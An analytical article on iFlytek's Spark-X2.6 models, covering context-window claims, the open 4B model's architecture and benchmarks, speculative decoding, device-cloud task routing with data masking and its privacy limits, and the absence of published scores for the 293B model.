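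The column also gives a baseline for the fourfold training speedup, which the other launch reports lack. A job on Feixing-2 with 2 trillion tokens and a sequence length of 256,000 took 1.2 months instead of 4.5, a 3.75-fold speedup. That length is only a quarter of the advertised context window. A 1.2-month stage would fit into the 45 days between X2.5 and X2.6, which again points to continued training.

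A cluster of 10,000 cards with 64 GB each can be divided into 625 groups of 16. In the assumed design, each group has room for two full windows, so the cluster could process 1,250 at once. It could hold about 56,000 contexts of 32,768 tokens. These are upper limits, since the cards also need working memory. With this capacity, a provider can offer a million tokens to everybody only if few people use them at the same time. The lower tiers help by storing the contexts of users who are reading an answer or waiting for a tool.

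### Accepting a million tokens and using them

The advertised window is a nominal length, meaning the software accepts that many tokens without an error. The effective length is how much text the model can process before its answers become noticeably worse. It is often shorter, because the training data may include few very long texts and sparse attention can leave out a passage the answer depends on.

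In the simplest long-context test, known as the needle in a haystack, a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. Many models pass because the question shares words with the hidden sentence. *RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) adds harder tasks, such as finding several needles, following a chain of variables and listing the most frequent words. It counts a context length as effective if the model scores above 85.6% at that length, which is the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. Only about half of the models advertised at the time as handling at least 32,000 tokens met this standard at 32,000.

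*NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, removes the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models do better, but a simple needle test can miss a drop this large.

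OpenAI's MRCR test uses conversations of up to a million tokens. Each conversation contains near-identical requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce its response to a particular one. An agent needs a similar ability when it has edited a file ten times and must recall the seventh version.

The launch reports give no score for the 293B model on any of these tests. To support the million-token claim, iFlytek would need to publish scores for the version it serves to customers at several lengths, such as 32,000, 128,000, 256,000 and 1 million tokens. A version with full attention or an uncompressed cache could perform better in tests than the one customers use.

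## What was open-sourced: the 4-billion-parameter model

Outsiders can download the 4B model and run their own long-context tests on it. They cannot do this with the 293B model, although Global Times reports that iFlytek "open-sourced" a 293-billion-parameter model and does not mention a smaller one.

### What anyone can download

XHToken's release-day collection held only versions of the 4B model. A month later, on 24 November 2026, the repository descriptions on SparkLLM's page at the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode mentioned only the small models X2.6-4B, X2.5-4B and X2.5-1.7B. Neither page offered the 293B model or a 1.7B version of X2.6. 界面 may have counted September's 1.7B model as part of the new family.

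iFlytek had made the same split in September. Its subsidiary 词元星火 (roughly "Token Spark") opened the two small X2.5 models on 1 September, 科学网 reports, and the 293B version followed separately six days later. Customers use that version through an API, an interface that sends their text to iFlytek's servers and returns the answer. In October 吕 found API prices for both X2.5 and X2.6 on iFlytek's website. On its Hugging Face profile, SparkLLM calls the Spark family "proprietary". Global Times probably applied the news about the small model to the large one because both carry the name Spark-X2.6.

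| | 293B model | 4B model (X2.6) | Small X2.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base model (before post-training) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed versions | No | FP8, INT8, INT4, GGUF | FP8, INT8, GGUF |
| Code for running the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data and training code | No | No | No |

The compressed versions store each parameter in fewer bits. FP8 and INT8 use eight bits instead of 16, which halves the file to about 4.1 GB, and INT4 reduces it to just over 2 GB. Hugging Face lists the INT4 version as a 2B model, although it is the same network. The file packs two 4-bit parameters into each byte, and the site presumably counts each byte as one parameter. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. On release day the GGUF version had about 5,200 downloads and the uncompressed version had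 482, so most early users probably wanted to run the model on their own machines.

Under the Apache 2.0 licence, a company that builds on the 4B model can keep its changes secret, as long as it passes on the licence and marks the files it changed. The licence does not restrict what the model is used for, so a user may, for example, train it further to answer requests it now refuses.

The release is not open source in the strict sense, because the training data is not described in enough detail for another developer to rebuild the model. SparkLLM lists web pages, books, academic publications, code and encyclopedias as pre-training data for the small X2.5 models. It mentions extensive studies of the best mixture but gives no proportions or list of datasets.

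Outsiders can measure the 4B model's speed, memory use and accuracy at any context length. They can also test how it responds to harmful requests, which matters because the launch reports contain no safety results. They can't check directly whether the training data included test questions, but they can look for indirect signs, such as the model completing a question from its first half. They would learn little from these tests about the 293B model, which is a different kind of network and more than 70 times as large.

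Loading the model with Transformers, the usual Python library, requires turning on the "trust_remote_code" setting. This lets Python code from the repository run on the user's computer, so a cautious company would read that code first.

### Sliding windows and the size of the cache

The 4B model's 36 layers come in groups of four. Three layers in each group use sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and the previous 511 tokens, and the fourth uses full attention. X2.6-4B keeps this pattern from X2.5-4B, and SparkLLM still tags the new model with the old architecture name, "spark2_5", on its download page.

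Information can travel beyond a single sliding window because each layer builds on the output of the one before. When a token reaches the second sliding layer, its vector already contains information from the 511 tokens before it, and their vectors contain information from still earlier tokens. With only the 36 sliding layers, information could travel at most 36 × 511 tokens, or about 18,400, so a detail at the start of a million-token text could never affect the answer. The nine full-attention layers remove this limit because each can bring in information from any distance in one step.

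The saving in memory follows from the cache formula given earlier. One layer stores 4 KiB of keys and values per token. For a text of *n* tokens, the whole cache takes

4 KiB × (9*n* + 27 × min(*n*, 512))

The second term stops growing at 54 MiB, because a sliding layer can delete everything that has left its window.

| Tokens in the text | All 36 layers with full attention | The 4B model's pattern | Saving |
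|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 72 MiB | 72 MiB | none |
| 8,192 | 1.1 GiB | 0.33 GiB | 70% |
| 131,072 | 18 GiB | 4.6 GiB | 75% |
| 1,048,576 | 144 GiB | 36 GiB | 75% |

The saving cannot exceed 75%, since a quarter of the layers keep every token. Widening the window from 512 to 4,096 tokens would hardly matter at long context lengths, because the fixed part would still be only 432 MiB.

Software saves this memory only if it uses the sliding-window pattern, and some doesn't. ApX's *Spark X2.5 4B*, a page on hardware requirements, estimates 144 KB per token and 1.13 GB for 8,000 tokens. These are the figures for full attention in every layer, so they are more than three times too high. In a user's test on Hugging Face, X2.5-4B ran out of memory on a 16 GB machine at 131,072 tokens with the sliding-window saving switched off. The cache alone would have needed 18 GiB, as the table shows.

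On such a machine, the operating system and the compressed weights might leave 8 GiB for the cache, enough for about 230,000 tokens. Few phones or ordinary laptops will get near a million tokens, which requires 48 GB of memory or more unless the software also compresses the cache. Some software sets a much lower limit. The version litert-community converted for Google's on-device software has a cache of only 4,096 tokens, 1/256 of the advertised window.

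### One student from several teachers

SparkLLM pre-trained the small X2.5 models on about 20 trillion tokens, then trained them on long texts and fine-tuned them. More unusually, it then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of several domains, including reasoning, programming, tool use and instruction following, instead of training one model on every kind of task.

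The team then combined the specialists into one model with a method it calls MOPD. It does not spell out the abbreviation, but other developers, including Xiaomi, use it for "multi-teacher on-policy distillation", which fits the team's description. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output probabilities. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it generated itself.

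Suppose the student is solving a programming task. It writes an answer, and the programming specialist reads it and computes how probable each token would have been if the specialist had been writing. For every token, the training program calculates

ln(*p*ₜ ÷ *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability and *p*ₛ the student's. If the student chose a token with probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the result is +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the result is −2.30, and training makes it less likely. On the student's own text, the result is zero or negative on average, and it averages exactly zero only if the two models agree completely.

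Distillation gives feedback on each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single score for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. It also reduces the damage that training on later domains tends to do to what the model learned in earlier ones. But a student that only imitates its teachers will seldom do much better than the best of them.

This design would also suit a release only weeks after the last one, because a team can retrain the programming specialist, leave the others unchanged and repeat the final merger. SparkLLM may have done this for X2.6-4B, but it has given no details of the model's improved post-training.

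The new model has three levels of thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer: none, low and high, according to Local Model Watch's *「Spark-X2.6-4B-DSpark」テキスト生成モデル* (2026). Thinking is on by default in X2.5-4B, and users can only switch it on or off. 新浪科技's *讯飞星火 X2.6 正式发布* (2026) also lists controllable thinking among the small model's main additions. This control is useful on a slow device, where a long chain of reasoning can take minutes.

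XHToken published the base models of both X2.6-4B and X2.5-4B, so anyone can compare them to check whether post-training was the only change. If it was, their parameters should be identical. Small differences would point to additional pre-training, perhaps on long texts, since SparkLLM also claims better long-context performance.

SparkLLM writes that it trained the small X2.5 models on "Huawei Ascend clusters", which is more specific than anything iFlytek said at the launch about the hardware used to train the 293B model. The company probably trained the large model on Huawei chips too, but SparkLLM does not say which generation of Ascend it used. The instructions for running X2.5-4B cover Huawei's new 950DT and two older generations, but they concern inference only.

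### How good are the small models?

iFlytek claims that X2.6-4B matches or beats models of about 9 billion parameters. Local Model Watch repeats this as the developer's own claim and gives no scores for the model. The detailed results for X2.5-4B show how far its predecessor already was from that goal.

SparkLLM compared X2.5-4B with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 on 21 tests, with thinking switched on. It tested its own models and took the rivals' scores from published model cards and papers where it could (marked † below). It apparently ran the rivals' remaining tests itself.

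| Test | What the model has to do | X2.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | Call software functions correctly | 65.1 | 50.3† | 66.1† | 37.4 |
| τ²-bench | Serve a simulated customer with tools | 75.1 | 79.9† | 79.1† | 69.0† |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 40.9 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 41.6 | 38.8† | 53.1† | 44.2† |
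| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix longer, harder software problems | 44.4 | 29.4† | 33.8† | 21.9† |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | 90.7 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 82.1† |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 56.3 | 57.0† | 63.0† | 55.3† |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 67.4 | 67.2 | 77.2 | 72.8 |

X2.5-4B beat Qwen3.5-4B, its closest rival in size, on 19 of the 21 tests. It also beat Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than twice as many parameters, on 14 of them. Given these results, iFlytek's claim for the new model seems modest.

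However, X2.5-4B did better on the tests where SparkLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B itself, winning 10 of 13, than on those where it used published scores, winning only four of eight. The two groups contain different tests, so this does not prove that the comparison was unfair. But a developer knows the best settings for its own model and usually spends less effort finding them for a competitor's. In two of SparkLLM's own runs, BrowseComp and VitaBench 2.0, the 9B Qwen model also did worse than the 4B Qwen model, which suggests that the setup may not have suited the larger model.

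X2.5-4B's scores in the two SWE-Bench rows are also odd. It did better on the Pro version, which is meant to be harder, while every other model with both scores did worse on it, usually much worse. SparkLLM may have used different software around the model for the two tests, or its training tasks may have resembled those in the Pro version. Since the weights are public, another team could repeat both tests with one setup.

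The model is weakest on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. On GPQA it only matches Qwen3.5-4B and trails the 9B model by almost ten points. A network with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, and better post-training can do little about that. If X2.6-4B has caught up with 9B models, it has more likely done so in tool use and programming than in knowledge.

Despite its long context window, X2.5-4B scored slightly below Qwen3.5-4B on AA-LCR, a long-document test with about 100,000 tokens of documents per question. No test in the comparison comes close to a million tokens.

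### What users have measured

The users tested X2.5-4B. Their memory and speed figures should also hold for X2.6-4B because the architecture is the same, but their quality findings may be out of date.

The most careful measurements come from JANGQ-AI's *Spark-X2.5-4B-JANG_6M*, the page for a compressed version made for Apple computers. JANGQ-AI gave the compressed and original models the same texts and compared their predictions at 15,839 positions. The version with about seven bits per parameter ranked the same token first as the original at 97.7% of the positions, and the 8.5-bit version did so at 98.7%. On an M5 Max, the 3.41 GiB seven-bit version generated 105 tokens per second, compared with 92 for the 4.07 GiB 8.5-bit version. Speed rises almost in proportion to the reduction in size, as expected when memory bandwidth is the limit.

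The same computer processed a short prompt at 5,046 tokens per second. At that rate a million-token prompt would take three and a half minutes, but it would actually take far longer, because the nine full-attention layers compare each token with all earlier ones, so the work per token grows as the prompt gets longer.

litert-community's version scored 94 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at both eight and four bits per parameter. Compression therefore seems to cost little on easy tasks. It might cost more on long ones, where a single wrong token can spoil everything after it. *Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning*, a project by a participant in a hackathon, tested both small models on GSM8K and two harder sets. It also examined whether the written reasoning supported each answer, checked for contamination (test questions in the training data) and compared results from Intel and Nvidia hardware.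 Nobody outside iFlytek can do that for the 293B model with the same control over the settings.

Several users ran into practical limits. In the test on the 16 GB machine, which had no graphics card, the model used up its output allowance on thinking and made an error in a coding task. Thinking and the answer share this allowance, so a low limit can cut the model off before it answers. For X2.6-4B, iFlytek advises switching thinking off for short extraction tasks, such as pulling an ID out of a document. MindStudio's *Spark X2.5 4B*, a hands-on review by a software vendor, found gaps in the model's language support. SparkLLM advertises more than 200 languages, but the download page for X2.6-4B tags only English and Chinese.

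### A faster version in December

On 4 December 2026 iFlytek's team published Spark-X2.6-4B-DSpark, a small extra network that speeds up the 4B model's text generation. It uses speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the device reads the main model's parameters from memory only once in either case.

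In each round, the draft model proposes seven tokens. The 4B model computes its own probabilities for all seven positions in parallel, then accepts or rejects the proposals from left to right. At the first rejection, it discards the rest and supplies a token of its own. If it accepts all seven, it adds an eighth. Each round produces one to eight tokens.

Under the standard acceptance rule, possible outputs have the same probabilities as if the 4B model had generated everything by itself. If the draft gave a token the probability *q* and the 4B model gives it *p*, the program accepts it with probability min(1, *p* ÷ *q*). For example, if the draft gave "Hefei" 0.8 and the 4B model gives it 0.6, the program accepts "Hefei" three times out of four, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the 4B model's probability. After a rejection, the program chooses among the tokens to which the draft gave a lower probability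 than the 4B model does.

The draft model has 624 million parameters in five sliding-window layers. Besides the text, it receives intermediate vectors from five of the 4B model's layers. Local Model Watch counts 960 million parameters in the draft model's file, which is 336 million more. That is exactly the size of the 4B model's token table, so the file presumably includes a copy of it.

In iFlytek's tests, a round produced an average of 4.0 tokens with high thinking and 4.5 without thinking, both with random sampling. Mathematical text was easier to guess (4.6 to 5.2 tokens on the MATH500 test) than open-ended chat (3.0 to 3.2 on Arena-Hard). iFlytek also measured the speed on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card and an Apple M5 Pro. Local Model Watch gives the four results without saying which setup each belongs to, so the assignment in this table is inferred from the speeds.

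| Likely setup | Without draft model (tokens per second) | With draft model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 16 bits | 95 | 203 | 2.14× |
| M5 Pro, 16 bits | 31 | 77 | 2.50× |
| RTX 4090, about 4 bits | 226 | 447 | 1.98× |
| M5 Pro, 4 bits | 71 | 115 | 1.62× |

The RTX 4090 can read about a trillion bytes per second, so if it reads all 8.2 GB of parameters for each token, it can generate at most about 120 tokens per second. The first row fits that limit. The smaller gain with compressed models also makes sense, because the draft model's file is about 1.9 GB, which is small next to 8.2 GB but almost as large as a 4-bit copy of the 4B model. Drafting tokens therefore takes more time relative to generating them with the compressed model.

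iFlytek probably did not invent DSpark, despite its name. The American company Liquid AI used it for its own small models on 20 August, before the first small Spark-X2.5 models came out, and reported a speedup of up to 3.2 times in *Up to 3.2x Faster Inference with LFM2.5-DSpark* (2026). iFlytek's largest speedup on a single test was 2.94 times, on MATH500.

Ordinary users may have to wait before they can benefit from the draft model. On 4 December, Local Model Watch did not find its architecture in the lists of supported models for llama.cpp, vLLM or Apple's MLX. iFlytek ran its speed tests with llama.cpp and MLX, so it presumably used its own modified versions.

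## How work is divided between the device and the cloud

iFlytek uses the 4B model both to answer requests and to decide which tasks need the 293B model. Liu told the festival that people tend to send every question to the cloud, even when a phone or laptop could do part of the work, according to 科学网. Hardware is another reason for his interest in small models. As 每日经济新闻 summarises his speech, Chinese chips still lag behind Nvidia's but are good enough to train a model for a device, so iFlytek can compete there on more equal terms.

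### Four ways to run a task

In iFlytek's design, the 4B model runs on the user's device and acts as the router, which chooses where each task runs. This router is unrelated to the routers inside a mixture of experts. The model assesses how difficult the task is, whether it could do the task itself and how much protection the data needs, 澎湃新闻 reports. It then picks one of four modes.

| Mode | What leaves the device | Example |
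|---|---|---|
| Device alone | Nothing | Summarising local emails |
| Cloud alone | The whole request | A long programming task with public code |
| Cloud guides device | A general description of the task | Analysing confidential accounts by a standard method |
| Device and cloud each do part | Masked or harmless material | Reviewing a contract |

At the festival, iFlytek demonstrated the first mode with a robot company's manager who wanted a business review. The 4B model searched local emails for the regional teams' reports, added up the revenue and identified two teams that were quoting prices to the same customer. It linked its findings to the original emails. The computer was offline throughout, according to IT之家.

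摩羯商业评论 explains that the large model in the cloud can guide the device by breaking a general task into steps, which the device then carries out on the confidential files. For instance, the device might request a method for finding customers who are likely to pay late, then apply it to the company's own accounts. The request can still reveal something sensitive, such as an intention to dismiss a third of the staff, even if it contains no names.

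iFlytek has not published the rule that combines the three criteria. A sensible rule would start with ability, because sending a task away gains little if the small model can do it. For the remaining tasks, harmless material can go to the cloud whole, and sensitive material needs one of the joint modes. Some tasks fit none of the four, such as a hard question about a document that is too confidential to send even with the names masked. The system then has to accept a weaker local answer or hand the task back to the user, and the launch reports don't cover how it chooses.

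The difficulty of a task is hard to judge in advance. "Check this contract" could refer to a one-page order form or to 80 pages of clauses that affect one another. Fang, Han and colleagues note in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* that routers separate from the model often struggle to tell from the prompt how difficult a task is, especially when it requires complex reasoning. They propose that the model on the device should decide for itself when to call the cloud, and iFlytek does the same. Privacy is another reason to keep the router on the device, because a router in the cloud would have to receive a request before deciding that it should stay local.

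### The contract review from start to finish

In the second demonstration, the 4B model determined that it needed help to review a purchasing contract. According to 界面, the device first requested the user's permission to involve the cloud, then read the contract and marked the sensitive items. According to 吕, the screen showed company names, legal and authorised representatives, dates, bank accounts, banks and sums of money, with a count for each category.

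The device replaced sensitive items before sending anything to the cloud. Masking of this kind typically uses placeholders, so that "Hefei Robotics shall pay 300,000 yuan" becomes "[COMPANY_1] shall pay [AMOUNT_1]", and a list linking each placeholder to the original stays on the device. Users could also set their own masking rules. The device encrypted and uploaded the masked text only after the user had checked it, made any changes and approved it. The original file stayed on the device.

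The cloud model compared the masked contract with laws and regulations, looked for risks that arise from several clauses together, and searched for outside information. 科学网 reports that one risk it found came from the combination of acceptance and payment terms. For instance, if a contract let the buyer postpone the acceptance test and made payment due only after acceptance, the two clauses together could leave the supplier waiting indefinitely for its money.

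The results then went back to the device, which replaced the placeholders with the original text and produced a Word document with tracked changes and notes on the risks. This replacement is easy as long as every placeholder comes back unchanged. If the large model writes "the first company" instead of "[COMPANY_1]", the device can't look up the original name, so the program should check for missing placeholders.

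Masking can also remove information the cloud model needs to review a contract. Chinese law caps a deposit at 20% of a contract's value. If a contract worth 1 million yuan requires a deposit of 300,000, and the device has replaced both sums with placeholders, the cloud model cannot detect that the deposit is over the limit. The device could instead multiply every sum by the same secret factor. With a factor of 0.7, the cloud model would receive a deposit of 210,000 and a contract value of 700,000, so the deposit would still be 30% of the total. The device could then divide by 0.7 to recover the original sums.

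iFlytek has not explained how it handles such cases. 吕 writes that the system replaced some of the sensitive fields, so it may have left in the sums or dates that the review required. IT之家's statement that the most important sensitive fields never left the device therefore depends on which fields count as the most important.

### Training the router with a critique model

iFlytek credits the router's accuracy to joint training based on a critique model. The Chinese term, *pingyu moxing*, contains the word for the comments that a teacher writes on a pupil's work, so the model presumably writes an assessment in words and may also give a score. The launch reports do not describe it further. 摩羯商业评论 adds only that iFlytek tries different ways of running the same task, evaluates the results and uses this feedback to adjust the routing.

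In reinforcement learning, for example, the system might run one contract review in three modes, and the critique model would grade each result out of 10. The training program would then subtract two points for using the cloud and five more if confidential text left the device unmasked.

| Mode | Quality | Cloud use | Exposed data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Each does part | 9 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
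| Cloud alone | 9 | −2 | −5 | 2 |

The program would then make the 4B model more likely to choose the joint mode for similar tasks. Written comments could add information that a grade lacks. For example, the comment "Missed the link between clauses 4 and 11" shows which skill the small model needs more training in.

界面 describes the training as alternating, which may mean that iFlytek trains the routing and the small model's other skills in turn. That would make sense, because some of the correct routing decisions change as the small model improves. A review that needed the cloud last month might now be possible on the device. For the other skills, iFlytek keeps a pool of teacher models in the cloud, and its training algorithm chooses among them based on the small model's current weaknesses.

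The method depends on the accuracy of the critique model. If the critique model misses mistakes in fluently written contract reviews, the router learns to keep such reviews on the device. A test that uses the same critique model would then count these decisions as correct.

### What 96.1% accuracy means

iFlytek says that the router's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 96.1%. In 1,000 tasks, that leaves 39 errors instead of 188. The company has not disclosed which tasks it used, who determined the right answers, or whether the router had to pick the exact mode or only choose between device and cloud. The mix of tasks matters too. If 60% of the test tasks belonged on the device, a router that always chose the device would score 60% without judging anything. Media OutReach Newswire's *iFLYTEK Unveils Spark-X2.6 and a Range of New Products* (2026), the company's English press release, mentions the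 combination of device and cloud but gives no routing figures.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight, although some do far more damage than others. The table compares two imaginary routers, each with 39 errors in 1,000 tasks. The damage figures are invented.

| Error | Cost of each | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, harmless task sent to the cloud | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Hard task given to the small model | 5 | 8 | 14 |
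| Confidential data sent unmasked to the cloud | 500 | 1 | 20 |
| **Total cost** | | **570** | **10,075** |

Both routers are 96.1% accurate, but the total penalty for router B's errors is almost 18 times as large. With these penalties, the router should send a hard task to the cloud only if the chance of exposing confidential data is below 1% (5 ÷ 500). A router trained only for accuracy might send the task even when that chance is nearly 50%.

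Running a hard task on the small model often does little harm, because the user notices the failure and tries again with the cloud. Data that has left the device, by contrast, cannot be recalled. The small model's errors can still do harm when the user doesn't notice them. For example, a user may sign a contract in which the model missed a dangerous clause.

界面 reports that iFlytek applies masking and user confirmation to tasks that go to the cloud, so users should catch some of the worst errors, such as the router choosing to send a confidential document there. They will catch fewer if they have to approve dozens of requests a day and stop reading them. To make its accuracy figure useful, iFlytek would need to publish a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

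### How much work the device can do

According to iFlytek, X2.6-4B can complete 41.9% of agent tasks on the device. The company compares this with 12.8%, but reports disagree about which model or models that figure describes. 界面 attributes it to mainstream models in the industry, and 每日经济新闻 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. 吕 writes that the device's share has risen from 12.8% to over 40%, which could suggest an earlier Spark model. Qwen3.5-4B is the most specific answer and probably the right one. If so, X2.6-4B probably improved on iFlytek's previous model, X2.5-4B, by less than 29 percentage points, because X2.5-4B already beat Qwen3.5-4B on most tests in September.

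吕 notes that iFlytek did not disclose how it calculated these shares. The Chinese reports mostly use the term "coverage", which could mean the share of tasks that the model finishes correctly or the share of task types that it can handle. Under the second meaning, a model might cover meeting bookings even if it gets four in ten wrong.

Liu also expects that 60% of work will eventually run on the device alone, 30% jointly and 10% in the cloud alone. He said this "should" happen in future, so it is a goal or forecast, not a measurement. Some reports apply the percentages to work, others to tasks or application scenarios, and the split could differ between these. If the percentages covered only agent tasks, keeping 600 of 1,000 on the device would cause at least 181 failures today, because the 4B model can complete only 419. iFlytek's next target for agent tasks is above 60%. The device's share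 could already be higher if simple questions and summaries are included.

The claimed savings are just as sensitive to the mix of tasks. IT之家 reports that joint work cuts token costs more than fivefold. 澎湃新闻 gives a saving of 44% in tokens for WinWork, iFlytek's platform for automated office work. If all tasks were equally long, Liu's split and a fivefold saving on joint tasks would leave

60% × 0 + 30% × 0.2 + 10% × 1 = 16%

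of the original cloud tokens, a saving of 84%. If the tasks that need the cloud alone were ten times as long as the others, the saving would fall to 44%. That this equals the WinWork figure is a coincidence, but it shows that a few long tasks can use up most of the tokens.

The contract review probably saves few cloud tokens, because the masked text is about as long as the original. Larger savings require the device to do most of the reading. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. A small local model read the document and exchanged messages about it with a large cloud model that did not receive the document. This cut cloud costs by a factor of 30.4, but the two models together achieved only 87% of the large model's performance. The small model had trouble reasoning over long texts and following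 instructions with several steps.

The team then had the cloud model divide each task into simple questions about short passages, which the local model answered in parallel. This reduced the saving to a factor of 5.7 but raised performance to 97.9% of the large model's. iFlytek's fivefold figure is therefore plausible for tasks of this kind. But the local model's answers still go to the cloud, and they may contain facts the user wanted to keep private.

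Routing whole tasks to one model or the other can also save a lot of money, but the savings vary widely. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong, Almahairi and colleagues kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by over 85% on a conversation test, 45% on multiple-choice exam questions and 35% on school mathematics. *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices* describes a much finer division, in which the large model helps the small one only with critical tokens. This method is less suitable for confidential documents, because the large model normally needs the preceding text to predict the next token.

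### What masking does not hide

If the detector finds each sensitive item with a probability of 99%, and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one item in about 39% of contracts that contain 50 such items (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the user notices half of the missed items, about 22% of these contracts will still go to the cloud with at least one item exposed. The launch reports give no detection rate, and 吕 cautions that the accuracy of detection and the completeness of the masking depend on how a customer uses the system.

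*PAPILLON* (Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when a local model removed private details from users' requests before consulting a stronger model in the cloud. The best system gave high-quality answers to 85.5% of requests and limited the leakage of private details to 7.5%. That is a large reduction, but a law firm might not accept the remaining leakage.

Even perfect detection would not make the text anonymous. A contract might describe 40 walking-robot joints built to an unusual specification and due at a factory in Wuhu in March. A competitor could probably guess the buyer without seeing its name. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inference, using details that remain after software has removed the obvious identifiers. It found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool failed to protect 74% of the information in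 a set of medical cases.

Language models have made such guesses easier. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used them to match pseudonymous online profiles to other profiles of the same people in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. A model that can search the web is especially well suited to this, and iFlytek's cloud model searches for outside information as part of the contract review. Nothing suggests that iFlytek tries to identify its customers' partners, but masking alone would not prevent this.

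iFlytek may not even need to guess who the customer is, because a request to its cloud normally comes from a registered account. Replacing the customer's own name in the contract then hides little from iFlytek. Encryption protects the text on its way to the cloud, but the servers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can read it. From then on, privacy depends on who has access to the servers and how long they keep the text.

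Masking is still much better than uploading the original, particularly for bank account numbers, which a thief could misuse directly and a reviewer rarely needs. If material would be revealing even without names, a company could process it with a stronger model on its own server. *ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies routing among the device, a nearby "edge" server and the cloud. iFlytek sells an office machine on which companies can run large models privately, but the company's description of its router includes only the device and the cloud.

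## Measured performance of the large model

iFlytek has published very little that would let a customer judge how well the 293B model handles the hard tasks sent to the cloud. Global Times reports the company's claim that the model performs about as well as leading systems on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The article names no benchmark or rival and gives no scores. 界面 adds only that the results come from international public test sets. 吕 gives the model's size, context window and prices, but no test results. Liu may have shown scores on his slides at the festival, but the text of these reports does not include them.

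iFlytek's model team was far more open about the small X2.5 models, for which it published a full table of scores. On 24 November SparkLLM's page still had no scores for the 293B model.

Companies usually publish good results, so the missing table is mild evidence that the large model does not clearly beat its rivals. But the table may also be missing because the institutions that buy access to the large model care more about Chinese hardware and data security. A free model has more need of a public table, to attract developers.

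No independent score for the 293B model had appeared in general news coverage or web searches by early December 2026, but a specialist leaderboard may have one. The most likely are Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many developers' models; Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers; and the Chinese projects OpenCompass and SuperCLUE. Outsiders can test the model without its weights because iFlytek sells access through its API.

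### Coding tests that would allow a comparison

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is a natural comparison because it also has a million-token context window and is built for long coding tasks. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a news digest from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its scores from June 2026. The scores are presumably Zhipu's own, since the digest credits the download site Hugging Face.

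| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | 293B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a command line, such as setting up software | 81.0 | None found |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix long, difficult problems in real software | 62.1 | None found |

The digest also ranks GLM-5.2 second to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on three tests with coding tasks that take hours: FrontierSWE, PostTrainBench and SWE-Marathon. These tests come closest to the long-horizon tasks for which iFlytek claims a breakthrough, so its results on them would be the most useful it could publish.

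A score for the 293B model would be comparable with another model's only if both were tested under the same conditions. In a coding test, a separate program gives the model its tools, passes on its commands and stops it when time runs out. A better program can raise the score without any change to the model. Allowing more attempts can too. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent, counting the best of three raises its score to 87.5%. iFlytek would need to state the test version, the surrounding software, the limits on time and thinking, and the number of attempts. Ideally it would also run a rival model under the same conditions.

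### An exam result for X2

The best independent evidence is about X2, the large model from February. An education research institute at the newspaper Yangcheng Evening News gave eight models Guangdong's 2026 university entrance exam, according to 中金在线's *8款大模型同场高考，讯飞星火物理类、历史类双线站上700分* (2026). X2 scored 708 out of 750 on the physics track, tying with Claude Opus 4.8 for first place. On the history track, it was the only model to score above 700. The other six models were Qwen-3.7-Max, Doubao-2.1-Turbo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, ChatGPT-5.5-Pro and Gemini-3.5-flash.

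This test used a more careful procedure than many company tests. Every model received the same prompt and had one attempt, with no follow-up. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and worked solutions against the official criteria, without knowing which model had written them.

However, the article promotes iFlytek's education products and omits details that could easily break a tie. Candidates in Guangdong take Chinese, mathematics and English, either physics or history, and two of four other subjects. The article does not specify which two of those four counted towards each total, or whether the institute converted the marks in them to a common scale, as the province does for human candidates.

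The institute used the best version on each developer's website, and such versions often have extra tools such as web search. If search was on, a model could have found solutions posted after the exam in early June. Some developers also had stronger models than the ones tested. Gemini-3.5-flash, for example, belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line.

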